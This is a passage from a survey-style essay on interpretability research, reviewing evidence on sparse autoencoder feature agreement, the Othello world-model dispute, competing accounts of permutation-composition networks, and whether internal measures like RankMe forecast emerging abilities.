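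Training begins from random numbers, so two researchers can end up with different dictionaries. To compare them, researchers usually count two features as the same if the cosine similarity of their directions is at least 0.7 (an angle of about 45 degrees or less). This is a close match in a space with thousands of dimensions, where two random directions are almost always nearly at right angles.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two dictionaries of about 131,000 features on the same activations from the language model Llama 3 8B. The dictionaries differed only in their random starting points, but just 30% of the features matched. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and not a list of the features the model truly uses.

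Agreement also depends heavily on the settings. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained three dictionaries at each of several settings on the smallest Pythia model. With 64 features active at a time, 64% of the features in one dictionary had matches in both of the others. With 256 active at a time, only 3% did. Most features there were rarely or never active, but even among the rest, only about 16% had such matches.

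Autoencoders can perform similarly and still learn different features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on different amounts of data from Google's Gemma 2 2B. One trained on 50 million tokens reconstructed the model's activations almost as well as one trained on 500 million, but only 29% of their features strictly matched.

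Some of this disagreement may be harmless. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries on GPT-2. They found that the features that reappeared in nearly every run accounted for most of the dictionaries' ability to rebuild activations and preserve the model's predictions. The features that rarely reappeared mostly responded to punctuation, word fragments and other surface patterns. Even these covered much the same region of the activation space in each run, though the individual features differed. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) reports that a different method of calculating feature strengths makes dictionaries more consistent, so part of the disagreement comes from the tool rather than the network.

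### Features that persist across dictionaries

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, offer the strongest case that there is a stable structure to find. They assume that a network builds its activations from a fixed set of "atomic" features by adding together only a few for each input. They prove that, if these features occur in enough combinations, no other exact dictionary can describe every input with fewer features at a time, and any smaller dictionary must use at least twice as many for some inputs.

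If atomic features exist, why do autoencoders disagree? Peng and colleagues' answer is that most dictionaries are too small to hold all the atoms. They prove that, under certain conditions, a dictionary that is too small will still recover the most common atoms, and that a larger one will recover more. From this they derived three predictions, which they tested on dictionaries with between 512 and 131,072 features:

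- Many features in a small dictionary should reappear in every larger one. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of size 4,096 had matches in all five of the larger dictionaries.
- Dictionaries trained on different texts should agree on the features that are common in both. Between 26% and 59% of features matched. For principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions along which data vary most, the median was 1% and the maximum 15%.
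- A large enough dictionary should contain both broad features and their narrower versions. Earlier researchers had seen broad features break up as dictionaries grew, so that a feature for words beginning with "a" gave way to separate ones for "ab" and "ap". The theory implies that the broad feature should return in still larger dictionaries. It did, and recovery of both broad and narrow features was best at the two largest sizes.

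The third prediction was the riskiest, because the usual view was that larger dictionaries would contain ever finer features. The evidence is mixed. When Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller dictionaries as many active features as the largest ones, the broad feature for "a" no longer disappeared. Its temporary loss may therefore have come from too strict a limit on active features rather than from dictionary size. The first two predictions are less demanding, since "many" could mean 30% or 70%.

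The theory helps explain why Paulo and Belrose found so much less agreement. A dictionary of 4,096 features should contain mostly common atoms, while one of 131,000 should also contain many rare, less reliable ones. Paulo and Belrose did find more agreement between smaller dictionaries. Their matching rule was also stricter, since it compared encoders as well as decoders, and they studied a different kind of model.

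Peng and colleagues tested only embedding models, which turn text into vectors for purposes such as search and do not write text. Their results describe what the vectors contain and do not show that a network uses the features for any task. When they compared dictionaries from two embedding models, about 11,000 of the 131,072 features, or 8%, had close counterparts.

### How much agreement is enough?

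One reply to this disagreement is explanatory pluralism, the view that several explanations of the same thing can be good ones. Philosophers of science usually defend it for explanations that answer different questions or simplify in different ways. Méloux and colleagues held both the question and the type of simplification fixed, so this defence does not cover the rival explanations they found. They note, however, that physicists accept a similar case, in which the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics posit different basic quantities but make the same predictions.

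Emergence requires only one suitable map, so rival explanations do not rule it out. But if nearly every network that computes XOR has thousands of suitable explanations, we learn little from finding one except that the network computes XOR.

A second reply is to judge explanations by whether they help us predict and control the network. If two explanations make the same predictions in every case, we may not need to choose between them. If their predictions differ, we can try far more inputs and interventions on a language model than on a network with four inputs, and some of these might tell the explanations apart. But the standard has to be demanding, because Yavuz's 12 neurons gave some control over the answers to capital questions without explaining how the model got any capital right.

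Researchers can also report their results over all defensible settings. Psychologists developed this approach, often called multiverse analysis, because a researcher free to choose how to analyse her data can make almost any result look significant. Mahale proposes a version for circuits, in which the analyst lists every setting that a competent colleague could defend, with a citation for each, and reports what share of them lead to the most common statement. With a tolerance of 20%, at least 80% of the settings would have to agree, but for GPT-2 only 41% did.

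To build a better circuit, *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) prunes the same map of a model's internal connections under several settings and keeps only the connections that survive every time. On Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the surviving core was about one-fortieth the size of all the circuits combined. Copying in the core's activations from a prompt with a different answer moved the output 57% as far towards that answer as copying in the activations from all the circuits did, compared with 20% for a random set of the same size. But the settings differed only in how strictly they pruned, so agreement was much easier to achieve than in Mahale's experiment.

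The result of a multiverse analysis depends on which settings people consider defensible. Agreement may fall for uninteresting reasons if they include settings that accept circuits that perform no better than guessing, and it will rise if they include many near-duplicate settings. Agreement also doesn't guarantee that the answer is right. Analysts who all tested neurons by setting them to zero could agree on Yavuz's 12 neurons and all be mistaken about what those neurons do.

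An internal-structure definition is about coarse-grained variables, so those are what analysts need to agree about, but Mahale compared connections and layers. Two analysts of a network that adds might find the carry in different neurons, and their circuits might share no connections. They still agree about the variable if both predict the same wrong answer after a researcher pastes in a carry. If their predictions differ, they disagree about the structure itself, and the intervention will show that at least one of them is wrong.

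## Has evidence ever overturned a claim about internal structure?

Experiments have changed published claims about internal structure, which suggests that such claims can be refuted. This happened in two long-running disputes about small networks, one over a network trained on the board game Othello and the other over networks trained to combine permutations. Both disputes also included experiments that looked like tests but could hardly have failed.

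### A network trained on Othello moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. One move can change many squares, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds which square.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer to predict the next move in Othello. They used 20 million games of random legal moves, with each move represented by one of 60 tokens, such as "C5". They gave the network no rules or information about the board. In new games, its top prediction was legal 99.99% of the time, compared with less than 7% before training.

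To test whether the network had just memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. A network relying on memorised games should have failed after that opening, but this copy's error rate was only 0.02%.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which can only take weighted sums of the activations, were wrong about at least 20% of squares, not much better than the 27% or so on an untrained network. Probes with an extra non-linear layer were wrong about only 1.7% of squares at best, compared with about 26% on the untrained network. If training had not taught the network to track the board, the non-linear probes should have had similar error rates on both networks. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board, and that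 this representation appeared to be "nonlinear in an essential way".

To test whether the network used this information, the researchers adjusted its activations until the probe's output for one square changed, for example from white to black. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting as errors both the illegal moves it predicted and the legal moves it missed. If the network had not used the edited information, its predictions would still have fit the old board and averaged 2.68 errors. They averaged 0.12. On boards that no legal game could produce, the edits reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06.

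These results are stronger than they may look. The researchers compared equal numbers of predicted and legal moves, so predicting an illegal move meant missing a legal one, and any imperfect case had at least two errors. An average of 0.12 errors therefore means that at least 94% of the edits produced exactly the right set of moves. The researchers also trained the probe only on board positions, not legal moves, so it could not have learned the answers itself, as a flexible alignment map can.

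### Mine and yours

Within a year, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) overturned the claim that the representation was non-linear. The paper studied the same network and found that it represented each square relative to the player about to move, as "mine", "yours" or "empty". Linear probes for these categories were up to 99.6% accurate, while linear probes for colours reached at most about 75%. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost the same advantage for "mine" and "yours".

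The colour probes failed because no weighted sum of whether a disc is "mine" or "yours" and which player is to move can give the disc's colour. A disc is black if it is "mine" and black is to move, or if it is "yours" and white is to move, which is a form of the "exclusive or" problem. A probe that recognised empty squares but guessed the colours of the others would score close to 75%, because about half the squares are empty in an average position.

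Nanda and colleagues also edited the board in a simpler way, by adding the direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activations in each layer. The predictions followed the edits, with average errors falling from 2.72 to 0.10. When they erased a disc by adding the "empty" direction, errors fell from 2.73 to 0.02. The predictions should not have followed the edits if these directions had only been correlated with the board. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, repeated the linear probes and also reported near-perfect edits.

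The original paper concluded that any representation of the board lacked a simple linear form, and the results from Nanda and colleagues showed that this was wrong. The same results made its claim that the network tracks the board more convincing, because a linear probe is less able to compute the board state itself. Nanda and colleagues say that their results add to the earlier work and do not contradict it, but that is true only of the claim about tracking the board.

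One of their predictions failed too. If the network always used the board to find legal moves, the correct board should appear in an earlier layer than the correct moves. But from about move 30, halfway through the game, the correct moves often appeared first. The researchers suggest that simpler rules may be enough late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. Editing the network's internal board still worked in these positions, with an average of 0.112 errors, so the network probably has more than one way to find legal moves.

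### One model of the board or many local rules?

In 2024, researchers who traced individual neurons challenged a different part of the original account. They agreed that the network represented the board, but thought it probably did so with a large collection of local rules. One neuron applied roughly this rule: if the latest move was A4, and B4 and C4 were already occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to the opponent. The neuron didn't apply it elsewhere on the board. It also fired incorrectly when B4 or C4 held the other player's disc, and later layers corrected the error.

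They found similar specialisation in how the network chose moves. A human player needs only one rule to cover all 1,036 local arrangements of discs that make some move legal. Single neurons in three of the network's layers identified about three quarters of these arrangements almost perfectly.

If the network had learned one general procedure for flipping discs, we might expect to find that procedure at work all over the board. The evidence against such a procedure is suggestive, but the researchers could not rule out that the network also contained one. The 60 squares are initially 60 unrelated tokens to the network, so even an orderly method might need separate neurons for each part of the board.

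This challenge is compatible with the successful edits, because a network could build its representation of the board from hundreds of rules and then use that representation to choose moves. Under the schema for emergence, the edits are evidence that the network uses the representation, but the local rules count against its simplicity.

Later work has mostly extended the question to more models and settings. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report up to 99% accuracy in recovering the board with an unsupervised method, and very similar board features in all seven models. This similarity suggests that the original result was not a quirk of one network. However, a set of local rules could also produce similar features, so the finding does not settle how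 compact the mechanism is. *MetaOthello* (2026) extends the Othello work with a controlled study of transformers that have more than one world model.

### Is "weak" a fair description of the evidence?

Krakauer and colleagues call the evidence that the network uses the board to predict legal moves "weak". This is too harsh a description of the published interventions. Two editing methods changed the predictions as expected in the great majority of cases, including on boards that could never occur in training.

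The description is easier to defend if it refers to the whole ability. Li and colleagues got their best results by editing five layers in succession, because later layers also draw on activations that the edit has not changed. In one example, the network restored the original disc in the next layer. The edits therefore show that the network acts on an altered board when the alteration is thorough, but it may also act on other information, as the late-game results suggest.

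Krakauer and colleagues' definition of emergence also requires the board to screen off the details beneath it. If the board screens off the history of the game, the network should respond identically to different sequences of moves that lead to the same position. None of the edits tested this. Their doubts about compactness are also better supported than their doubts about causation.

### Testing a world model on new tasks

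Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, developed a test that comes closer to screening off. They define a world model as a rule φ that assigns every input x to a state φ(x). In Othello, the input is a sequence of moves and the state is the resulting position. They gave each position a random label, 0 or 1, trained the network further on a small set of labelled games, and recorded its predictions for other games. They repeated this with many random labellings and calculated two scores:

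R = P(same prediction | same state)

D = 1 − P(same prediction | different states).

A network that has learned the world model should treat two routes to the same position alike, which gives a high R, and tell different positions apart, which gives a high D. Both scores are necessary because a network that predicted 1 for every game would get a perfect R but a D of zero.

The test measures how the network behaves, while a probe measures only what its activations contain. The test's scores also depend only on whether two inputs share a state, so the difference between "black" and "mine" would not have affected them.

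The networks trained on Othello had only a weak tendency to generalise according to the board position. They grouped games more by which next moves were legal, so they tended to treat different positions alike when those positions allowed exactly the same moves. This grouping is poor evidence of a deeper model because it already contains the answer to the task the networks were trained on, much as grouping pairs of numbers by their sum contains the answer to addition.

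Vafa and colleagues also trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, representing each solar system as a sequence of 1,000 observations of positions. The network predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. The researchers then gave it a few examples of the force on a planet. A network that had learned Newtonian mechanics should have been able to predict the remaining forces from those few examples, but this one predicted them badly. The formulas that best described its predictions did not resemble Newton's law of gravity and changed with the set of solar systems used.

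This is good evidence that the network had not learned Newton's laws in a form it could use elsewhere, but it doesn't rule out every compact representation. Kepler predicted orbits very well using ellipses before anyone had a theory of gravity, and a network that had learned his laws might fail the same test. Vafa and colleagues think the network relied on piecemeal heuristics, since it appeared to follow different laws on different data.

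The Othello results also don't contradict the successful board edits, because the edits show what a network uses for its original task, while further training shows what it can easily learn next. A network could use the board in its middle layers but keep mostly the legal moves in its last layers, and further training might build on the legal moves. Still, networks that scored better on the test also learned related tasks better, so the claim that a network has a world model has a consequence beyond the ability that first suggested it.

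### Rival algorithms for combining permutations

The dispute about permutations began with a much simpler task. Researchers trained networks with one hidden layer of 128 neurons to take two permutations, or rearrangements, of five objects and name the permutation that results from performing one after the other. Five objects can be rearranged in 120 ways, so there are 14,400 possible pairs, and the researchers could check every one. Mathematicians call these 120 permutations a group because combining any two gives one of the 120, and each can be undone.

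Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the networks multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers. Suppose the inputs are a and b. According to this account, the network

- converts each permutation into a matrix,
- multiplies the two matrices to get the matrix for the combination ab, and
- scores each possible answer c by multiplying that matrix by the one that undoes c and adding up the diagonal of the result.

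The simplest matrices for permutations of five objects are five-by-five grids whose diagonal entries add up to the number of objects left in their original places. Doing ab and then undoing c leaves all five in place only if c is the right answer. The networks usually used a four-by-four version that contains the same information.

The evidence looked strong. In the main network, two patterns predicted by the algorithm explained 84.8% of the variation in the scores. When Chughtai and colleagues removed the directions in the activations that corresponded to the matrix for ab, the network's loss, a measure of error, rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing at random. Removing those directions should have done little harm if the network had not used them.

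In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied the same type of network on the same task but concluded that it used cosets instead. These are sets of permutations that agree in some respect, such as all those that move object 1 to place 5. Suppose the first permutation moves object 1 to place 3. The combination will move it to place 5 only if the second permutation moves whatever is in place 3 to place 5. In this account, a neuron receives one number that depends on the first permutation and another that depends on the second, and the two cancel when the intermediate places match. Neurons of this kind for all 25 pairs of objects and places would be enough to identify the answer.

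Almost all the neurons fitted this description. When Stander and colleagues removed the ones that did not, 126 of 128 networks lost no accuracy. They found no sign of matrix multiplication except in a simple one-dimensional case. They could also explain much of the earlier evidence. Adding up the diagonal and counting the cosets that ab and c share are both ways of counting the objects that ab and c put in the same place. The two algorithms therefore predict similar scores, so the original match between predicted and actual scores did not show which one the networks used.

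### How the tie was broken

Stander and colleagues also altered the networks in ways that, under their theory, should help or harm performance. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) repeated these interventions on networks trained to add numbers modulo 53, keeping only the remainder after division by 53. Because 53 is prime, the group these numbers form has no smaller groups inside it except the trivial one, so a network cannot use the coset algorithm. The table gives the average accuracy after each intervention.

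| Change to the network | Permutations of five objects | Addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the encodings of the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one encoding | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the signs of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace the neurons' activation function with absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with an average of 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
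| Add noise with an average of −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

Every change had the same kind of effect in both groups. The interventions would have appeared to confirm the coset theory even where it had to be false, so their success was weak evidence for it.

Wu and colleagues then found structure that both earlier papers had missed. The four-by-four matrices shuffle a set of five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space, one for each object, and each neuron uses a pair of these points. Weights built from these pairs are combinations of matrix entries, as the first paper had reported, and constant on cosets, as the second had. Wu and colleagues also proved the converse, that any weights with both properties must come from a set of points like this. Both earlier papers had described individual neurons correctly, but neither had fully explained how the neurons worked together.

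The new account also explains why Chughtai and colleagues found that networks learned one type of four-by-four matrix much more often than another. The more common type needs at least 5 points, and so 25 neurons to cover every pair, while the other needs at least 10 points and 100 neurons.

To test these explanations, Wu and colleagues turned each one into a proof about the network's accuracy. A program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly and calculates how far the right answer's score exceeds the others. It then calculates the most the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. If the margin is larger than that difference, the real network must also be right. The share of input pairs that pass this test is a guaranteed minimum for the real network's accuracy, even if the explanation is false.

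An explanation also has to make the proof shorter than testing every input. The new account does this because, in the idealised network, an answer's score depends only on how it differs from the right one, so checking one pair of inputs covers all 14,400. On average, the program took 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for testing every input.

Across 100 networks trained on permutations of five objects, the coset explanation always gave a guarantee of 0%. The new explanation averaged 50.4%, with nearly 100% for about half the networks and 0% for the rest. When the researchers examined the failures, they found that 45 of the 100 networks did not fit the new explanation, for example because some pairs of points had no neurons. Among the other 55, the average guarantee was 91.7%.

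The proofs exposed gaps in the researchers' own explanation. Wu and colleagues do not treat a guarantee of 0% as a refutation, because the calculation may have been too pessimistic. They see the reverse problem with interventions, where a failure is strong evidence against an explanation but a success is only weak evidence for it.

The matrix side of the dispute has since gained more support from theory. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) proves that networks trained on arbitrary finite groups learn features built from the groups' basic matrices. This supports the matrix side's account of which features networks use, but the dispute was mainly about how a network combines them.

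### Particular claims and the label "emergent"

Experiments refuted the claim that the Othello network had no simple linear code for the board. They also refuted the expectation that it would always compute the board before the moves. The proof programs led researchers to networks that did not fit the new account of permutations. In each case, researchers had specified which representation the network used and what should follow from it.

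None of these results decided whether an ability was emergent. The 2022 Othello paper, which described a non-linear representation, and the 2023 paper that replaced it with a linear one both have "emergent" in their titles. Any suitable representation satisfies the definition, so an ability can still be called emergent after one candidate is rejected if another takes its place. The 45 networks that did not fit the account of permutations may still have compact mechanisms that nobody has described.

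A complete search can rule out more than one candidate at a time. The group of permutations of five objects has only 156 subgroups, and Stander and colleagues compared every neuron with all of them. If none had fitted, the coset theory would have been false for those networks, but other descriptions that don't rely on cosets would still have been possible.

In the Othello case, nobody has said how short a description must be to count as simple. A list of 1,036 local patterns is much shorter than a list of 20 million games but much longer than the rule in the game's instructions. Two researchers could therefore agree about every probe, edit and neuron in the network and still disagree about whether its ability is emergent.

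## Do internal changes come before a new ability?

Sceptics complain that analysts look for a representation only once they know the ability is there. Forecasting an ability from internal measurements avoids this complaint, because the forecaster has to make the prediction before the ability appears. To do so, she needs a precursor, an internal measurement that changes before the ability shows in test scores.

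Internal-structure definitions do not require internal changes to come before a new ability, since a representation and the ability it produces could appear together. But if the ability appeared first, the representation could not have produced it, so timing can refute particular claims about structure. Accurate forecasts of new abilities from internal measurements would show that those measurements do more than redescribe a network's scores.

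### Grades of prediction

Researchers use the word "predict" for achievements of very different difficulty. From weakest to strongest, they may

- fit a finished run, by building a measure from the final network and showing that it rose before the ability did,
- predict a held-out task, by estimating its learning curve from other tasks in the same run,
- predict a new run, by fixing a rule on some training runs and applying it to others that differ only in their random starting points,
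- predict a larger or otherwise different model, by applying the rule after the size, data or training settings have changed, or
- register a forecast, by publishing the rule and the standard for success before the run takes place.

At every grade, the forecast has to be more accurate than one made without looking inside the model. For example, Barez and colleagues report that language models learn words in an order that depends mainly on how common the words are in the training data. An internal measurement that recovered this order would add little to a forecast based on word counts.

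### Adding on a circle

The best-known precursors come from a small transformer that learned addition modulo 113. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got the training sums right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all the others right. Researchers call this delayed jump in accuracy "grokking".

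The finished network added by rotation. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 is a turn of 270° followed by a turn of 150°, which ends at 2. The network did something similar on several circles at once. On circle k, the number a sits at the angle 2πka/113, and the network's score for a possible answer c is roughly a weighted sum, over the circles, of

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113).

Every cosine equals 1 when c is the right answer. A wrong answer can give a cosine close to 1 on one circle but will give much lower values on others. This network used five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

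Nanda and colleagues turned this explanation into two measures. For the restricted loss, they kept only the five circles' contribution to the network's output and measured the error, which shows how well the rotation method works alone. For the excluded loss, they removed that contribution and measured the error on the training sums, which shows how well the network performs using memorization.

Between about epochs 1,400 and 9,400, the network's ordinary scores hardly changed, but the restricted loss fell and the excluded loss rose. The network was gradually moving from memorised answers to rotation. Its error on new sums dropped suddenly only later, as weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, removed the memorised answers.

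This is good evidence that an ability that appears abruptly can develop gradually inside the model, but the analysis works only after training has finished. Someone watching at epoch 5,000 would not have known which five of the 56 possible circles to keep, and there are about 3.8 million ways to choose five. Nanda and colleagues also tracked how concentrated the weights were on a few circles, which does not require knowing which ones. That measure rose sharply only during the final phase, when the ability was already appearing. They say they could not have predicted when the change would come.

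The right measure also depends on the task. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) proposes one measure that tracks grokking well in modular addition and another for modular multiplication. An analyst who does not yet know how a network will solve its task cannot be sure which measure to watch.

### Suppressing a structure during training

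A measurement that rises early may be unrelated to the ability that follows. One way to test this is to interfere with the structure during training. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues did this in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) with BERT, a language model trained to fill in hidden words. Like other transformers, BERT has attention heads, components that determine which other words the network draws on as it processes each word. Some heads in a trained BERT specialise in grammar, for instance by linking a verb to its object.

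The researchers scored how often the network's attention pointed to the right grammatical neighbour. They measured ability with BLiMP, a test of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical. In each of three training runs, the network's loss fell steeply between steps 20,000 and 30,000. The attention score rose sharply at the start of this fall, and the BLiMP score began to climb soon afterwards. The jumps still appeared with continuous metrics. But the researchers dated each jump by finding the sharpest bend in the whole curve, which is possible only once the run is well past it.

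They then trained networks with a penalty for attending to grammatical neighbours, and neither jump was clearly visible. After 100,000 steps, these networks scored 67% on BLiMP, compared with 74% for ordinary ones. Guessing would score 50%, so the penalty removed about 30% of the ordinary networks' advantage over guessing. The attention pattern evidently helps, but the networks learned much of the grammar without it. The penalty also made them worse at filling in hidden words and at a broader set of language tasks, so some of the loss in grammar may reflect general damage.

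Other results count against using the attention score as a forecast. Rewarding the pattern throughout training did not raise the final BLiMP score. Among networks trained in the same way from different starting points, those with more of the pattern were not better at the task. A structure can matter for an ability even if its strength does not predict which network will perform better.

The study also complicates the idea that new abilities come from simpler representations. Chen and colleagues estimated how many dimensions the activations occupied. Consistent with this idea, the number fell steeply just before the attention pattern appeared, but it rose between then and the jump in grammatical ability.

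### General measures of complexity

Both of these studies required substantial knowledge of the mechanism. Other researchers have looked for measures that work for any network. One is the local learning coefficient, which comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics. It describes how many nearby settings of the weights are almost as good as the current one. As ε shrinks, the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the current loss shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, where λ is the coefficient.

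Suppose a network has two weights and its loss is w₁² + w₂². The settings with a loss below ε form a disc whose area is proportional to ε, so λ = 1. If the loss is only w₁², the second weight can take any value, so these settings form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, and λ = 1/2. The network still has two weights, but it is effectively simpler because only one of them affects the loss.

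In 2024, Jesse Hoogland and colleagues used the coefficient to divide a language model's training into stages. Billa (2026), in *Anatomy of Capability Emergence*, reports that they found the coefficient changed before the model's behaviour did. Billa compared the coefficient with four other measures in five small transformers, which had between 405,000 and 85 million weights. Each transformer learned eight tasks, such as copying, sorting and multiplication, at three levels of difficulty. This gave 120 emergence times, but Billa counts only about 40 independent cases because the levels of a task resemble one another.

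The most successful measure was RankMe, which estimates how many dimensions a network uses to represent a task. The analyst collects the activations for a set of examples and calculates their singular values, which show how far the activations spread along each of several perpendicular directions. If pᵢ is the share of the total belonging to direction i, then

RankMe = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

With two equal singular values, the shares are 0.5 each, and RankMe is exactly 2. With singular values of 9 and 1, the shares are 0.9 and 0.1, and RankMe is about 1.4 because the second direction contributes little to the total.

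In every model, RankMe fell sharply in the first 200 training steps and then partly recovered. For modular arithmetic, it fell to about 2 at every model size. Billa connects this value with the circles that Nanda and colleagues found, since a circle needs two dimensions. But RankMe fell thousands of steps before the networks could do the harder versions of the task, so they probably had not formed the circle by then.

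Billa counted a measure as a precursor if its changes correlated best with later changes in performance and that correlation was stronger than 0.3. The table gives the share of cases in which RankMe met this standard. Hard tasks are those that took more than 1,000 steps to learn.

| Weights in the model | All tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 405,000 | 86% | 100% |
| 1.8 million | 87.5% | 100% |
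| 7.4 million | 37.5% | 75% |
| 25.2 million | 25% | 75% |

Billa attributes the decline in the middle column to the easy tasks, which the larger models learned during the initial fall in RankMe, too early for any internal change to come first. However, the figures in the bottom row are not quite consistent. Half the tasks were hard, so a rate of 75% among them would make the overall rate at least 37.5%.

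The local learning coefficient never changed before performance in the 24 cases. It changed at the same time in 23 and later in one. Billa calculated it only for the smallest model, and suggests it may behave differently when a network learns many tasks at once. The other three measures, which describe the gradients or the curvature of the loss, changed before performance in about 62%, 50% and 17% of cases in that model.

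These rates can be calculated only after a run has finished, because they require the full curves of both the measure and the performance. In a harder test, Billa used the lowest value of RankMe early in training to predict which of two tasks a model would learn first, where guessing would be right half the time. The prediction was right for 88% of pairs with one easy and one hard task, but anyone could have ordered most of those from the task descriptions. It was right for 78% of pairs of hard tasks, mostly because sorting was clearly the easiest and multiplication the hardest. For pairs of easy tasks, it was right only 27% of the time.

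The most demanding test used pairs of tasks that models of different sizes learned in different orders. A fixed ranking of difficulty cannot explain these reversals, so predicting them correctly would suggest that an internal measurement captures more than task difficulty. RankMe predicted the direction of the reversal in only 26% of cases.

RankMe did no better on real language models. Billa measured it on seven sets of prompts, covering skills such as grammar and arithmetic, at checkpoints of three Pythia models. The early fall appeared again. But in the 160-million-weight model, RankMe changed after performance did, and in the 410-million-weight model the results were mixed. In the largest model, with 2.8 billion weights, RankMe showed no distinctive change around step 65,000, when the model's arithmetic was known to change abruptly. Billa attributes these results to a mismatch between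 the prompts and the training text, and some of the prompt sets were also very small. Both problems would be hard to avoid in practice, because developers do not train language models on neatly separated abilities.

### The learning curve of a held-out task

Liu, Sun and colleagues had more success with language models in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), but on a different question. They tested published checkpoints from four model families, with 410 million to 13 billion weights, on 91 short tasks. Fifty-three were simple, such as turning "run" into "running" or putting a word into capitals. The other 38 combined simple steps, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING".

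The models learned the tasks in similar orders. When a task counted as emerged at 80% accuracy, the average rank correlation between two models' orders was 0.81, where 1 means identical orders. In 54 of 76 comparisons, a combined task emerged no earlier than the tasks it was built from, and in three it emerged before both.

This agreement depends on how one defines emergence time. The average correlation was 0.86 when the threshold was 50% accuracy and 0.79 when it was 80% sustained over three checkpoints. It fell to 0.53 when the threshold was half of the model's own best score on the task, and to 0.50 when it was 80% of that score. Liu and colleagues reasonably object to relative thresholds, since a model that never gets beyond 4% would count as having learned the task at 2%. But fixed thresholds can inflate the agreement, because the researchers ranked all the tasks a model never learned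 joint last, so two models will agree more if they fail at the same tasks.

The researchers examine the model's internals using function vectors, which are averages of its activations while it performs a task. They give the model a prompt with a few worked examples, such as "eat, eating; jump, jumping; run", and record the activations at the last token before the answer. Averaging over many prompts removes most of what is particular to "run" or "jump" and leaves what the prompts have in common, which is the task.

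They then predicted the learning curve of each combined task from the curves of the other tasks, giving more influence to tasks with similar vectors. The similarity of tasks i and j, with vectors vᵢ and vⱼ, is

K(i, j) = exp(−‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖² / 2s²),

where s sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. A standard method, kernel ridge regression, converts the similarities into a weight for each known task. If the weights were 0.7 for one task and 0.3 for another, and the model scored 80% and 60% on them at some checkpoint, the predicted score on the held-out task would be 74%.

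Across nine models, the average R² was between 0.68 and 0.84, and the average error was between 7 and 20 percentage points. Liu and colleagues define R² as the squared correlation between the predicted and actual curves, so a prediction 20 points too low throughout could still score 1. Most learning curves also rise during training, so even unrelated ones tend to correlate, which makes a high R² less impressive. A plain average of the other tasks' curves would be a useful comparison, but the researchers compare only two versions of their own method. When they left out the other combined tasks, the average error grew by about 13.5 points.

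The method also does not forecast later performance. Its weights are the same at every checkpoint, so its predictions about timing come entirely from the other tasks' scores at that checkpoint. To predict performance after 500 billion tokens, the analyst has to wait until the model has trained on 500 billion tokens and then test it on the other tasks.

The prediction also requires a model that can already do the task at least some of the time. Liu and colleagues do not say which checkpoint supplied the vectors, but they averaged only over prompts that the model answered correctly, so a model that could not yet do the task at all would have had no vector for it. They also dropped tasks whose curves stayed nearly flat, mostly word-reversal tasks, which models rarely learned. The study therefore shows that tasks with similar representations have similar learning curves, but not that a representation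 can be used to predict an ability the model still lacks.

### Heads that copy

The clearest evidence about timing concerns a simple ability. If "Juana Flores" appears in a text and "Juana" appears again later, a good language model will predict "Flores" next. Two kinds of attention head can produce this prediction together. A previous-token head marks each word with the word before it, so "Flores" is marked as following "Juana". When "Juana" appears again, an induction head finds the word marked this way and copies it.

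Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied a repetition task of this kind in Pythia models of five sizes, with ten training runs of each. Larger models learned it earlier on average, but runs of the same size learned it at quite different times, and some of the smaller models never did. The right attention patterns appeared between the same two checkpoints as the ability, so at this resolution they could not have been used to predict it.

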